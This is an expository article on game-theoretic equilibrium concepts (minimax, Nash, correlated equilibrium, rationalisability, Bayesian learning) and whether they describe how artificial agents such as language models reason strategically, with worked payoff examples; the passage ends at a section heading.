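# Game-Theoretic Equilibrium as a Model of How Artificial Agents Reason Strategically

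## Games, payoffs and the main equilibrium concepts

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the best choice for one party depends on what other parties choose. Its central concept is equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Mathematicians first developed the theory for parlour games such as poker, and economists later applied it to markets, auctions and bargaining. Computer scientists now use equilibrium to predict what artificial agents will do, to train them, and to judge how well they play. Whether equilibrium also describes how these agents reason is disputed.

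A theorist can model a mind as a player in a game with other players, as with a poker program, or as a game whose players are the mind's own parts, such as competing drives. The same definitions apply in both cases, but the claims are different, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

A game, unlike an ordinary decision, involves an opponent who is also reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with a river and three bridges. The first bridge is safe, falling rocks kill one in ten of those who cross the second, and cobras kill one in five on the third. A traveller without enemies takes the safe bridge, but a fugitive must also avoid an armed pursuer waiting at the far end of one of the bridges. The safe bridge is the obvious choice, so the pursuer will wait there, which gives the fugitive a reason to risk the rocks. The pursuer can follow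 that argument too, and the reasoning continues without end because any reason for the fugitive to pick a particular bridge is equally a reason for the pursuer to wait there.

### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann found a way out of this regress in a 1928 paper on the theory of parlour games. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) traces his argument. He began by defining a game broadly as a series of events, some settled by chance and some by the players' free choices, with a rule that fixes each player's gain at the end. He then simplified this by introducing the strategy, a complete plan for what a player will do in every situation that could arise. Each player can therefore choose a strategy before play begins, without knowing what the others have chosen. Players can account for chance events by using expected values (the average of the possible gains,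 weighted by their probabilities). The result is the modern definition of a game as a set of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Even chess reduces to this form, with both players simultaneously choosing one plan each from an enormous list.

In 1838 the French economist Augustin Cournot analysed competing firms by assuming that each takes the other's output as given. Critics thought it irrational for a firm to ignore its rival's reaction. Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, points out that the concept of a strategy resolves this objection. A firm that reacts to its rival has a larger set of strategies than Cournot allowed, but it still chooses among them independently.

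Von Neumann proved that a solution exists for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, but he could not prove this for games in general. In the following example, the row player chooses Top or Bottom and the column player chooses Left or Right. The numbers are the row player's payoffs, and the column player receives the same numbers with the sign reversed.

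| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | −1 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | 1 |

Suppose first that each player must choose a single row or column. Choosing Top guarantees the row player at least −1, while choosing Bottom guarantees only −2. The column player can hold the row player to at most 1 by choosing Right. These two values, −1 and 1, differ, and the players' best responses form a cycle. The row player wants Top against Left, the column player wants Right against Top, the row player wants Bottom against Right, and the column player wants Left against Bottom.

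Von Neumann closed the gap with mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, from which the player draws at random; a pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. Let the row player choose Top with probability p. If the column player chooses Left, the row player expects 3p − 2(1 − p), which is 5p − 2. If the column player chooses Right, the row player expects −p + (1 − p), which is 1 − 2p. The first expression rises with p and the second falls, so the worse of the two is as high as possible where they are equal:

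5p − 2 = 1 − 2p, hence p = 3/7.

The row player therefore plays Top with probability 3/7 and Bottom with probability 4/7, and expects 5 × 3/7 − 2 = 1/7 whatever the column player does. If the column player chooses Left with probability q, Top earns the row player 4q − 1 on average and Bottom earns 1 − 3q. Both equal 1/7 when q = 2/7. The column player can therefore keep the row player from expecting more than 1/7 by playing Left with probability 2/7 and Right with probability 5/7.

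The two guarantees meet at the same number, which game theorists call the value of the game. The minimax theorem states that they always meet when each player has finitely many pure strategies. If h(x, y) is the row player's expected payoff when the players use mixed strategies x and y, then

max over x of min over y of h(x, y) = min over y of max over x of h(x, y).

The left side is the most the row player can guarantee, and the right side is the least the column player can hold the row player to. Neither player needs to outguess the other. The row player could announce the probabilities 3/7 and 4/7 in advance and lose nothing, as long as the actual draw stays secret.

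The fugitive's problem has a solution of the same kind. If the pursuer cares only about killing the fugitive, and never misses when waiting at the right bridge, the game is zero-sum in the fugitive's chance of survival. The fugitive should take the safe bridge with probability 36/121, the rocks with 40/121 and the cobras with 45/121, while the pursuer should wait at the three bridges with probabilities 49/121, 41/121 and 31/121. The fugitive then survives about 60 per cent of the time. The fugitive uses the most dangerous bridge most often because the pursuer has the least reason to guard it.

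### Exploitability

The same arithmetic yields a measure of how far play is from equilibrium. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the strategies of the others. Exploitability is the amount that players could gain by switching to a best response, each taking the other's strategy as it stands, added up over the players. (Some researchers divide the sum by the number of players, so figures from different studies are not always comparable.)

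At Top and Left, the row player gets 3 and cannot do better against Left. The column player gets −3 but would get 1 by moving to Right, a gain of 4, so the exploitability of the pair is 4. It is 2 for Top and Right, 3 for Bottom and Right, and 5 for Bottom and Left. None of the four is zero, so no pair of pure strategies is stable. At the mixed strategies worked out above, neither player can gain by changing strategy, so exploitability is zero.

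A player's winnings can be a poor guide to exploitability. If both players choose by tossing a fair coin, the row player averages 1/4, which is more than the value of the game. If only the column player switched to Right, that average would fall to 0. If only the row player switched to Top, it would rise to 1. The column and row players could therefore gain 1/4 and 3/4 respectively, so the pair of strategies has an exploitability of 1.

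### What the payoffs measure

All of this weights payoffs by their probabilities and averages them, which needs justification because a person may well prefer a certain 100 dollars to an even chance of 250, although the gamble is worth 125 on average. Von Neumann avoided the difficulty in 1928 by treating payoffs as sums of money, and did so again in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), written with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The two published a proper justification in the second edition, in 1947. They showed that if an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy a few conditions, the agent acts as if maximising the expected value of some number attached to each outcome. That number is the agent's utility, and the payoffs in a game are utilities.

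The conditions, or axioms, are these in plain words:

- The agent can rank any two options or is indifferent between them, and the ranking never runs in a circle.
- If the agent prefers A to B, then a gamble between A and B is better than B for certain and worse than A for certain.
- No outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it must outweigh everything else.
- Only the final probabilities matter. A gamble whose prizes are further gambles is worth the same as the single gamble with the same overall chances.

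Later textbooks usually state the independence condition explicitly. Under this condition, an agent who prefers A to B must also prefer a gamble between A and some third outcome to the same gamble with B in place of A.

The proof also shows how to find the numbers. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday to a book and a book to nothing, and we assign utility 1 to the holiday and 0 to nothing. The book's utility is then the probability at which the agent is indifferent between the book and a gamble that yields the holiday with that probability and nothing otherwise. If that probability is 0.6, the book has utility 0.6. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and everything else follows from the agent's choices. Utility therefore summarizes preferences and need not correspond to any feeling of satisfaction, and one agent's utilities cannot be compared with another's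 without some further assumption.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern granted that the first axiom is open to doubt, since a person cannot always say which of two things they prefer. If an agent's choices violate the axioms, no set of utilities represents them, so the numbers an analyst writes into a payoff table do not describe that agent.

### The stable set

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book gives the minimax solution for two-player zero-sum games but does not include Nash equilibrium. For games with more players, they assumed that the players would form coalitions and asked how a coalition would divide its proceeds. They answered with the stable set, which Shubik (2017) lists among the book's contributions. One division of the proceeds dominates another if some group of players all prefer it and have the power to bring it about. A set of divisions is stable if no division in the set dominates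 another in the set and every division outside the set is dominated by one inside it.

Suppose three players must divide one unit by majority vote. The three divisions in which two players take a half each and the third gets nothing form a stable set. Any other division leaves at least two players with less than a half, and those two can vote for an even split between themselves. No division in the set can displace another, because switching between them benefits only one player. The theory does not determine which pair will form, and the game has other stable sets. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared a stable set to an accepted standard of behaviour in a society, where several such standards may be possible in the same circumstances.

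This is a cooperative theory, which assumes that players can make and keep agreements. The theory generally used today starts from the individual player's choice.

### Nash equilibrium

John Nash was a graduate student at Princeton when he supplied that starting point. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, considered games with any finite number of players, each with finitely many pure strategies, and dropped the requirement that gains and losses cancel. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. In symbols, if uᵢ is the payoff to player i, sᵢ that player's strategy and s₋ᵢ the strategies of everyone else, then

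uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy s′ᵢ.

Nash proved that every such game has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. For any combination of mixed strategies, he considered the set of combinations that are best responses to it. If two strategies are both best responses for a player, any blend of them is also a best response, so this set is convex. Payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, so when the original combination changes slightly, each new best response stays close to one of the old ones. By a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941, these conditions guarantee that some combination belongs to its own set of best responses, which makes it an equilibrium. The proof does not give a practical method of finding one.

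Nash noted that his result and the minimax theorem are equivalent in two-player zero-sum games. In the worked example, the mixed strategies (3/7, 4/7) and (2/7, 5/7) form a Nash equilibrium. Myerson argues that von Neumann did not extend the theorem to other games himself because he had stated it as an equality between what each side can guarantee. That equality has no counterpart outside two-player zero-sum games, whereas the idea of mutual best responses applies there without change.

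An equilibrium can leave every player worse off than another outcome would. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) traces the game to an experiment that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in January 1950. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, saw the payoffs on a blackboard there and invented the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. In the version with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

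| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection is the best response in either case, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and each player gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. Mutual cooperation has an exploitability of 4, because each player could gain 2 by defecting, while mutual defection has an exploitability of 0. Low exploitability therefore means only that no player can gain much by changing strategy alone, and both players may still have low payoffs.

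Dresher and Flood designed their experiment to show that equilibrium might predict behavior badly. Their players often cooperated, contrary to the equilibrium prediction, as have players in many experiments since. Holt and Roth still think the equilibrium is informative in such cases, because it explains why cooperation is so hard to maintain.

A different problem arises when a game has several equilibria. In the following coordination game, both players want to make the same choice, and both prefer that choice to be A.

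| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

There are two equilibria in pure strategies, one where both players choose A and one where both choose B. The second is worse for both, but a player who expects the other to choose B can do no better than choose B too. (There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses A with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of only 2/3.) Equilibrium selection is the problem of determining which equilibrium will be played. The answer affects the players' payoffs here, but not in a two-player zero-sum game, where Nash observed that all equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that players select an equilibrium using information that isn't in the payoff table. Anything that draws everyone's attention to one equilibrium, such as a custom or a precedent,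 can make it the sensible one to play. Myerson concludes that knowing every player's options and preferences is sometimes not enough to predict what they will do.

### Threats, private information and advice

Later theorists extended Nash's concept in several directions, and three of these extensions are now standard.

Reinhard Selten, a German economist, refined Nash equilibrium to rule out empty threats. Suppose a newcomer is deciding whether to enter a market. If the newcomer stays out, it gets 0 and the established firm gets 2. If it enters, the firm can start a price war, which gives both −1, or share the market, which gives both 1. It is a Nash equilibrium for the newcomer to stay out and the firm to plan to fight any entry. The newcomer would lose by entering against that plan, and the firm gets 2 whatever it plans, as long as the newcomer stays out. But if the newcomer did enter,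 the firm would do better by sharing than by fighting. Selten's solution, subgame perfection, requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that could be played as a game in its own right, including parts that the equilibrium never reaches. In a short game, one can find such an equilibrium by working backwards from the last move. Here, the firm would share the market after entry, so the newcomer enters.

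In poker and most negotiations, players do not know everything about one another. The economist John Harsanyi modeled this private information by letting chance move first and assign each player a type, which stands for whatever that player privately knows about their cards, costs or wishes. All the players know the probabilities of the types, but each sees only their own type. A strategy then specifies what a player would do as each possible type, and in equilibrium the action for each type is a best response given what a player of that type believes about the others.

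A sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays their own bid is a simple case. Two bidders each value the object at some amount between 0 and 100, with all amounts equally likely. If one bidder always bids half their value, their bids are spread evenly between 0 and 50, and a rival who bids b in that range wins with probability b/50. A rival who values the object at 60 then expects a profit of (60 − b) × b/50, which is greatest at b = 30. This is also half the rival's value, so it is an equilibrium for both bidders to bid half their values.

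Harsanyi also gave mixed strategies a new interpretation, in which players need not randomize. He showed in 1973 that the same frequencies arise if each player has some small reason, hidden from the opponents, for leaning one way or the other. The row player who chooses Top three times in seven may be acting deliberately each time and only look random from outside.

In 1974, Robert Aumann defined correlated equilibrium, which relaxes the assumption that players randomise independently. In his model, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately advises each player which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying, given what the advice reveals about the others. A shared signal can replace the mediator.

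Two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge illustrate the definition. If both yield, each gets 6. If one goes and the other yields, the one who goes gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both go, both get 0. Suppose a signal picks, with equal chances, "both yield", "only the first goes" or "only the second goes", and each driver sees only their own instruction. A driver told to go knows that the other will yield, and 7 is better than 6. A driver told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or to go, so obeying gives an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and disobeying gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, and each averages 5. Their combined average of 10 is more than they would get in any Nash equilibrium of the game.

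Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which each player's advice is independent of the others'. Correlated equilibria are often easier to compute because, as Myerson explains, the requirement that nobody gains by disobeying the advice is a set of linear inequalities.

All these concepts assume that players respond perfectly to one another and cannot inspect one another's reasoning. Level-k reasoning drops the first assumption by allowing for shallow thinking, and quantal response equilibrium drops it by allowing for mistakes. Program equilibrium drops the second assumption by letting players submit programs that can read each other's code.

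### How a language model plays a game

Many of the artificial agents in question are language models, which are neural networks that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. A language model becomes an agent when other software turns its output into actions and returns the results to it as new input. To have a model play the zero-sum game above, an experimenter writes the rules and payoffs into a prompt, asks for a choice between Top and Bottom, and uses a program to extract the choice from the reply. In a repeated game, the next prompt also contains a record of the earlier rounds. To estimate a mixed strategy, the experimenter asks the same question many times and counts the answers or, if the developer provides access, reads the probability the model assigns to each answer. The payoffs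 are numbers in the prompt, and the experimenter cannot tell from the design of the game whether the model has preferences that correspond to them.

### Prediction, advice and scoring

Researchers put equilibrium to three different uses, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

Holt and Roth describe two grounds for treating equilibrium as a prediction of what players will do. Players might be rational enough to work out the equilibrium, or they might know nothing of the theory and keep adjusting towards higher payoffs until no further change helps. Biologists rely on the second ground when they apply the concept to animal populations, since no one supposes that the animals are calculating. In some laboratory games with human subjects, behaviour soon settles at the equilibrium, but in others equilibrium remains a poor predictor however long the subjects play.

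Equilibrium has a different justification as advice. If an adviser recommends a strategy to every player and the recommendations are not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better to ignore the adviser while the rest comply. Only equilibrium advice passes what Holt and Roth call an announcement test, in which all the players hear the whole plan and nobody wants to reconsider. But a player who follows the advice is assured of a good result only if the others follow it too. Two-player zero-sum games are the exception, since the row player who mixes 3/7 and 4/7 can expect 1/7 against any opponent. However, the mix still earns only 1/7 against an opponent who always plays Left, while choosing Top would earn 3. Kjeldsen notes that critics have found the minimax solution too defensive for this reason.

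Equilibrium can be used to score agents rather than predict what they will do. Exploitability measures the distance from equilibrium, which scores zero. This works well for two-player zero-sum games, where a single agent can be scored by how far below the value of the game a perfect opponent could push its payoff. In other games, the score applies to the combination of players. If one player in the coordination game chooses A and the other chooses B, both get nothing, even though each strategy is part of an equilibrium. The pair's exploitability is 3, and there is no fact about which player made the mistake.

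Evidence against one use of equilibrium can leave the other uses unaffected. The cooperation in Dresher and Flood's experiment was evidence against equilibrium as a prediction, but defection was still a best response. A good score also does not show how a player chose its strategy. An agent that solves the equations to get 3/7 and an agent that has seen the answer before will be equally exploitable.

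## The view that artificial agents are the rational players the theory describes

People fit a theory of perfect rationality poorly because emotion, habit and social pressure affect their choices. Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, argue that machines may fit it better. AI researchers try to build agents that perceive the world and act to advance specified goals, which is close to what economists mean by a rational agent. Parkes and Wellman call the perfectly rational artificial agent *machina economicus*, after *homo economicus*, its human counterpart in neoclassical economics.

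The case for this view rests on how engineers build artificial agents. An economist who studies people has to infer their utilities from their choices and hope that those choices satisfy the axioms, whereas an engineer starts with the objective and looks for behaviour that maximises it. If a bidding program fails to maximise its objective, the engineer has a reason to correct it, and rivals have a reason to exploit it until then. Parkes and Wellman's argument requires only that AI come close enough to rationality for economists to gain something by treating it as rational.

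They extend the argument to the rules that govern how agents interact. A market designer must predict how participants will respond to the rules, and the design can fail if participants misjudge their own interests. In a 2015 Harvard SEAS interview, *The unintended consequences of rationality*, Parkes gave the example of the revelation principle, which lets a designer consider only rules under which each participant does best by reporting its preferences honestly. He thought internet advertising systems, where artificial agents trade, already used the principle.

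In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a bidder who values the object at 60 can do no better than bid 60, whatever the rivals bid. If the highest rival bid is 50, the bidder wins and pays 50, and no other winning bid would lower the price. If it is 70, winning would mean paying 70 for something worth 60. The bidder therefore doesn't need to predict the rivals' bids. In the earlier auction, where winners paid their own bids, bidding half one's value was a best response to a rival who did the same, but not to every rival.

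### Bluffing without psychology

Most games require players to form an opinion about the other players, which can seem to take human insight. In an early statement that the theory is about minds, John von Neumann reportedly told the writer Jacob Bronowski during the Second World War that chess was a form of computation, whereas real life consisted of bluffing and of asking "what is the other man going to think I mean to do". Today in Science History's *Bluff Quotes* takes the remark from Bronowski's *The Ascent of Man* and warns that it is probably a recollection, not von Neumann's exact words.

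Von Neumann's mathematics shows that a player can bluff well by calculation alone. Suppose two players each put 1 into a pot. The first is equally likely to get a high or a low card, and the second holds a card that ranks between them. The first player can either show the cards at once or bet 1 more. After a bet, the second player can match it and see the cards, or fold and lose the pot. If the first player bets only on high cards, the second can fold to every bet, and the first player breaks even over many hands.

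In equilibrium, the first player always bets on a high card and bets on a low card one time in three. A quarter of all bets are then bluffs, so the second player loses 1 on average by calling (2 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = −1), the same as by folding. The second player calls two times in three, so a bluff earns 1 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = −1, the same as showing the low card. Bluffing still helps the first player because it leads the second player to call when the first player has a high card, and the first player wins 1/3 per hand on average.

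*The emergence of bluff in poker-like games* (2009) argues that bluffing is optimal play, though it seems to come from human psychology. A machine that can calculate optimal play can therefore bluff without any feeling for deception.

### What rationality alone implies

The claim that rational players will play an equilibrium is harder to defend. Aumann (1987) pointed out in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* that each player in a two-player game has a reason to play an equilibrium strategy only if the other will too. This reasoning is consistent but circular, so it gives neither player a reason to play the strategy in the first place.

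Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out how far rationality narrows the strategies players might choose. Bernheim assumed that each player maximises expected utility given some beliefs about the others, and that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Both papers arrived at the concept of rationalisability. A strategy is rationalisable if it is a best response to some belief about the opponent that gives weight only to strategies the opponent could justify in the same way. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, note that this captures exactly what common knowledge of rationality implies.

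In the earlier coordination game, where matching on A pays each player 2 and matching on B pays 1, common belief in rationality rules out neither action. The row player can choose A, believing that the column player expects A and will choose it, while the column player chooses B, believing that the row player expects B. Each player's beliefs are consistent at every level, and neither doubts the other's rationality, but both get nothing because their choices don't match.

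Problems can arise even when a game has only one equilibrium, as in the following example, which Bernheim constructed. A chooses the row, B chooses the column, and A's payoff is listed first.

| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **a2** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **a3** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 | 0, 1 |
| **a4** | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 | 10, −1 |

Common knowledge of rationality rules out some strategies here. B should never choose b4, because tossing a coin between b1 and b3 does better against every row. A would choose a4 only in the hope of meeting b4, and A knows that B is rational, so A should not choose a4 either. Asheim and Dufwenberg describe the general procedure, which is to delete every strategy that some alternative beats whatever the opponent does, then repeat the test on the smaller game until no more strategies can be deleted.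 In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves only defection.

In Bernheim's game, the procedure leaves each player with three strategies. The only equilibrium is a2 and b2, which gives both players 3, but A can justify a1 by expecting b3. B would choose b3 if B expected a3, A would choose a3 if A expected b1, and B would choose b1 if B expected a1, which completes the cycle. Bernheim observed that if A played only a1 and a3, B played only b1 and b3, and they outguessed each other equally often, both would average 3.5, more than in equilibrium. However, if A thought b1 and b3 equally likely, A would choose a2 and expect 5, so the players keep to these strategies only while both are confident that they have guessed right.

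Bernheim concluded that whether players will choose equilibrium strategies is a question of psychology. Players who have agreed on an equilibrium beforehand will probably keep to it. Without an agreement, they depend on shared cues of the kind Schelling described. In an example Bernheim took from Schelling, two people must meet in New York without arranging a place. Two New Yorkers go to Grand Central Station and two tourists go to the Empire State Building, but a New Yorker and a tourist who know each other's background have no obvious meeting place. Two agents from different developers could also lack a shared cue, however well each maximises its objective.

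### What the players must know

Aumann and Brandenburger's *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995) sets out conditions under which rational players reach a Nash equilibrium. It begins by observing that if every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium. This follows directly from the definition, but it assumes that the players already know each other's choices, which they are trying to work out.

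Aumann and Brandenburger's main results assume knowledge of conjectures instead of knowledge of choices. A player's conjecture is the set of probabilities the player assigns to the others' choices. Knowing something means giving it probability 1, and something is mutual knowledge if every player knows it, whether or not they know that the others do. For two players, they proved that if the payoffs, the players' rationality and their conjectures are all mutual knowledge, the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Common knowledge is unnecessary, although many economists, including Aumann and Brandenburger, had written as though equilibrium depended on it.

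The zero-sum game with Top and Bottom shows how the proof works. Suppose the row player thinks Left and Right are equally likely. Top then has an expected payoff of 1 and Bottom −0.5, so the row player will choose Top. The column player knows the row player's conjecture, payoffs and rationality, so is certain the row player will choose Top, and will choose Right. But the row player knows this too, and so cannot think Left and Right are equally likely. The only consistent conjectures are the equilibrium probabilities, 2/7 for Left and 3/7 for Top. At these probabilities each player is indifferent between their two options, so neither can predict the other's choice.

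The result concerns conjectures because, as in Harsanyi's interpretation of mixed strategies, neither player has to randomise. The row player chooses a definite action, and the 3/7 describes the column player's uncertainty about it. The players' choices can therefore be far from equilibrium even when all the conditions hold. The row player may rationally choose Top and the column player may rationally choose Left, although the column player would have done better with Right. An experimenter who saw only those two choices could not conclude that either player had reasoned badly.

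Equilibrium among three or more players requires stronger conditions. Their payoffs and rationality must still be mutual knowledge, but their conjectures must be common knowledge. They must also have a common prior, meaning that any differences between their probabilities come from differences in their information. Otherwise, two players may disagree about a third, or a player may believe that the choices of two others are connected.

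Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate the second possibility with a three-player game. The first two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The third player chooses between a certain 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, the first two players show heads half the time, independently, so the bet is worth 1.5 and the third player takes the 2. But the third player may think that each coin is equally likely to be heads or tails but that the coins will match with probability three-quarters. The bet is then worth 2.25, so it is rational to take it. They show that this can happen when the players have a common prior but their conjectures are only mutual knowledge, and also when the conjectures are common knowledge but there is no common prior.

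These conditions are sufficient and not necessary. Players can stumble into an equilibrium while knowing almost nothing about one another.

### Common priors and correlated equilibrium

In Aumann's earlier result, a common prior and common knowledge of rationality lead to correlated equilibrium, even if players do not know one another's conjectures. He described the game as an outside observer would, by listing every possible state of the world, including what each player does in it. Each player has some private information about which state is true and chooses the best action given that information.

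Suppose a mediator knew the true state and told each player only which action their own information would lead them to choose. No player could gain by disobeying, because the recommended action is the best one given any information that would have led to it, and so is also the best on average across those cases. Since all the players use the same prior probabilities, a single distribution describes how often each combination of actions occurs. This distribution is by definition a correlated equilibrium, and the players reach it without a mediator by acting on their own information.

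The result describes the overall pattern of play but doesn't determine what happens on any single occasion. In the earlier example of the narrow bridge, both drivers yield a third of the time. Either would have gained by going, but neither knew that the other would yield.

All of this depends on the common prior assumption. Aumann defended it by arguing that people who have "always been fed precisely the same information" have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. He allowed that "information" might include experience, upbringing and even genetic makeup. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial. If upbringing and genes count as information, no two people have ever had the same information, and it is hard to say when they held the prior they are supposed to share.

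Aumann showed how much goes wrong without it. These are the row player's payoffs in a zero-sum game:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The only equilibrium is Top and Left, but suppose the players always avoid those two strategies. The row player believes there is a two-in-three chance that they will land on a 9, and the column player believes there is a two-in-three chance that they will land on a −9. Each expects to win 3 on average and is maximising given that belief, so neither sees a reason to change. But both players can't win on average in a zero-sum game, so at least one of them must be wrong.

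### Why zero-sum games are easier

In that game, each player has a reason to choose the equilibrium strategy whatever they believe about the opponent. Top guarantees the row player at least 1, and Left guarantees that the column player loses at most 1. Every two-player zero-sum game has strategies with guarantees of this kind, such as the 3/7 mix in the earlier example. To rely on such a guarantee, a player does not have to know the opponent's conjecture, share a prior, or assume that the opponent is rational.

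Aumann called this reasoning extremely compelling. He also noted that, with a common prior, every correlated equilibrium of a two-person zero-sum game is a mixture of pairs of minimax strategies, so the choice of equilibrium concept matters little. The psychologist Andrew Colman says that persuasive formal solutions exist only for these games, and that real interactions are seldom zero-sum even when they involve only two parties.

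The guarantee gives a cautious player or engineer sufficient reason to aim for equilibrium. But a rational player does not have to use the minimax strategy, and the two players in Aumann's example do not use theirs.

Parkes's example of a machine that had attained perfect rationality was a program for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player, zero-sum form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The program's success shows that a machine can compute an equilibrium in a hard game, but not that rational machines would reach one in games where the choice depends on what they expect of each other.

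### Which conditions artificial agents can meet

The case for artificial agents is strongest on the theory's condition that players know one another's payoffs. A developer can publish the objective of a trading or game-playing program, whereas people have to guess one another's utilities. However, a buyer who uses a program to negotiate has a reason to keep part of its objective secret, namely the most the buyer would pay. It is also uncertain whether language models have preferences stable enough to fill in a payoff table.

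Artificial agents could also come closer than people to having a common prior. Two agents that run on the same model have had the same training, and if they receive different prompts, the prompts can serve as the private information in Aumann's account. The case is weaker for agents from different developers, although their training texts may overlap. Even sharing a model is not enough, because Aumann's result requires consistent probabilities. If a model gives one set of probabilities as the row player and an incompatible set as the column player, the two agents have no common prior in his sense.

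People rarely know one another's conjectures, but Aumann and Brandenburger thought it possible. They imagined a car buyer who knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her. Published records of how a model plays could serve the same purpose. Published weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, would allow more, since anyone with enough computing power could run the model thousands of times on the same prompt and count its choices. Aumann and Brandenburger's simple observation also covers players who deliberately randomise, if the players know one another's probabilities. A language model that samples its answers does randomise, in a way that people seldom do.

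An agent that can read another agent's weights still does not learn its prompt from them, and a change in the prompt can change the choice. Prediction is also difficult if each agent tries to predict the other by running it, because each prediction then includes the other agent's prediction. Agents that are copies of one another, or can read one another's code, may need their own equilibrium concepts.

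Rationality remains the hardest condition to meet. Parkes did not expect machines to be fully rational, because some problems are too hard for any machine to solve optimally, and he thought that *machina economicus* might need its own economic theories. Aumann and Brandenburger showed that the players must also know that the others are rational. A perfectly rational agent that doubts its opponent's rationality may have good reason to abandon an equilibrium strategy. In the coordination game, for example, an agent should choose B if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to choose B by mistake. If the other agent makes no mistake and chooses A, both get nothing.

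## The view that equilibrium is where learning agents end up

Agents that play the same game many times can learn what their opponents will do by watching them, so they do not have to deduce it. If gradual adjustment can bring players to equilibrium, as Holt and Roth allowed, the demanding conditions on what players know matter less. Aumann and Brandenburger had to assume that players know one another's conjectures, but players who have met a thousand times could learn these from experience.

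The argument suits artificial agents, since most of them are products of learning. A game-playing program typically improves by self-play against copies of itself, and it can play more games in a day than a person could in a lifetime. A language model can also adapt during a repeated game without changing its weights, because each new prompt contains the record of earlier rounds. Whether such learning ends in equilibrium depends on the learning rule and the game.

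### Bayesian players

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, considered players who repeat a game without end and value later payoffs less than earlier ones. Each player knows their own payoffs but does not need to know the other players' payoffs or believe that the others are rational. Players start with beliefs about their opponents' strategies. A strategy here gives a choice after every possible history of the repeated game, so "cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever" is one strategy. After every round, players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which makes a hypothesis more probable the better it predicted what happened. They always play a best response to their current beliefs.

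In an earlier version of the paper, Kalai and Lehrer stated the main condition for two players. Each player's beliefs must contain a grain of truth, which means giving some positive probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy. Suppose the opponent in the earlier coordination game always chooses A, but the player thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance of this and a 99 per cent chance that the opponent tosses a coin every round. Ten As in a row are 1,024 times more likely if the opponent always chooses A than if the opponent tosses a coin, so after ten rounds the player is about 91 per cent sure of the truth, and after twenty rounds more than 99.9 per cent sure.

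Under this condition, the players' forecasts become accurate and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. A player who best responds to a nearly correct forecast is nearly best responding to what the opponent will actually do, and when every player does this, they are close to equilibrium. The result concerns only the play that occurs, since players learn nothing about histories that never arise. For example, a player who never chooses B will not find out how the opponent would have reacted to it.

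The theorem also doesn't specify which equilibrium the players will reach, and repeated games usually have many. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who cooperate until the other defects, and then defect permanently, are in equilibrium if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. A defector gains 2 once but loses 2 in every later round, and there will be at least one later round on average. Permanent defection from the start is also an equilibrium. Which one the learners reach depends on their initial beliefs.

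### When the opponent is learning too

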